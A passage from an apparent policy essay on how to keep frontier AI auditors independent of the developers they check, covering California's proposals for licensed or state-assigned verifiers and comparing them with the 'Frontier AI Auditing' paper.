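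OpenAI's four assessors aren't all paid by the same source, which should help, but OpenAI decides what each of them sees. If it left something out of the material it gave all four, they might all miss it, and four reassuring reports would be little better as evidence than one.

The models support pairing an embedded team with an outside evaluator. The embedded team could find problems and keep logs, and the outside evaluator could repeat the most important tests on the same version of the AI model. This would deter a side contract only if the developer could not choose or dismiss the outside evaluator. None of the current pledges includes that restriction.

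In an order of 18 September, California governor Gavin Newsom asked experts to study whether the state should require frontier developers to host a designated verifier on site (Random Lengths News, *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI "Kill Switch"*, 2026). He also envisaged verifiers checking developers' safety filings and testing an emergency shutdown system.

If one on-site verifier did all three jobs, it could promise to keep quiet about all of them, and nobody else could contradict it. Using separate verifiers for the shutdown system and the regular audits would cost more, but they would be harder to bribe. Random Lengths News reports that another proposal would have outsiders write developers' safety plans. Under AB 1405's rule on self-review, whoever wrote a plan should probably not audit it.

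### California's expert panel

The experts' report, released on 18 November, goes much further than the laws signed in September. It recommends that the state set baseline standards for all AI companies and require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026).

CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that California would license verifiers and could revoke the licence of any that lacked independence or expertise. The state would extend whistleblower protection to contractors and former employees. The panel also wants the state to consider assigning auditors itself, instead of letting AI companies hire them.

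State assignment would do more against collusion than anything in the table. Developers could no longer shop around for a verifier, and a verifier would no longer lose its next contract for an honest report. In the example above, this lowers the chance of exposure needed to deter collusion from 50% back to 30%. The experiment in Gujarat suggests that assignment would have real effects, though the pollution auditors there also had their readings checked by repeat measurements. Compulsory testing would also make access a legal right, so developers couldn't threaten to withdraw it, but they could still offer verifiers jobs.

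The recommendation is surprising because Gillian Hadfield, one of the panel's four members, has a proposal with Jack Clark that lets developers choose their verifiers. The panel asked the state only to consider having verifiers assigned, so she may have compromised rather than changed her mind.

Rif Saurous, who works at METR, told a state senate hearing in October that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies so that the companies keep working with them. This is firsthand evidence that auditors depend on AI companies, but it doesn't show that METR has softened any finding in return for access.

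A less promising recommendation is to add a surcharge to the fees AI companies pay auditors and spend the money on CalCompute, a planned public computing service. The surcharge would make thorough audits more expensive, which would give a developer with a choice of auditors one more reason to pick the cheapest. A levy based on a company's size would raise money without that effect.

The panel can't change the law, but legislators could introduce new bills from 7 December. CalMatters quotes the governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, promising to move quickly on incident reporting and shutdown powers. He doesn't say in that promise who should choose the auditors.

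### How the rules compare with *Frontier AI Auditing*

The most detailed proposal for such audits, *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), came out before any of these laws. It proposes rigorous outside checks of developers' safety claims, based on secure access to non-public information. Its many contributors include staff of METR, Apollo, Transluce and Fathom, who know the work well and whose organisations might gain from more of it.

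To protect auditors' independence, Brundage and colleagues want mandatory disclosure of financial relationships. SB 813 partly provides this by requiring verifiers to report relevant changes in their funding each year. AB 1405 doesn't require ordinary auditors to list their funders when they register. The accord and the embedding pledges leave disclosure to the parties, and Anthropic and Accenture didn't mention their other business together when they announced the evaluation.

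Brundage and colleagues also call for standard contract terms to stop developers from shopping for a favourable auditor. None of the laws in force requires such terms, and OpenAI set different terms for each of its four assessors. They also call for waiting periods for people who move between industry and auditing, in either direction. California requires one only for people who move from industry to auditing.

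The paper calls for urgent work on payment models that make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit. Both California laws let the developer pay the auditor. The non-profits that embed at their own expense are closer to that independence, but donors may not want to pay forever for a service that very rich companies need.

The paper's strongest safeguard is an "auditor of auditors", a non-profit modelled on the board that inspects American accounting firms. The non-profit could revoke an auditor's accreditation, and the government would approve its standards. California's agency has some of these powers but doesn't have to inspect auditors' work regularly, so leniency might go unnoticed until someone complained. The American accounting board is cutting staff, which shows that creating such a body isn't enough to keep it strict.

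Brundage and colleagues also grade audits on four levels of assurance. At the lowest, which matches the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the developer tells them. At the highest, which isn't yet feasible, they could rule out serious deception by the developer. The levels therefore measure how much an auditor has to trust the developer, and a captured auditor could still reach a high level if it had excellent access.

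More access also doesn't replace a second opinion. The paper suggests that groups without enough expertise could form consortia, which would make them less likely to miss something by honest mistake. But if a consortium agrees on a single report, its members can't race each other to publish. The open letter from evaluators in September came closer to what the models support. It asked developers to admit several groups and let them explain where they disagree, which no law or bill in the table requires.
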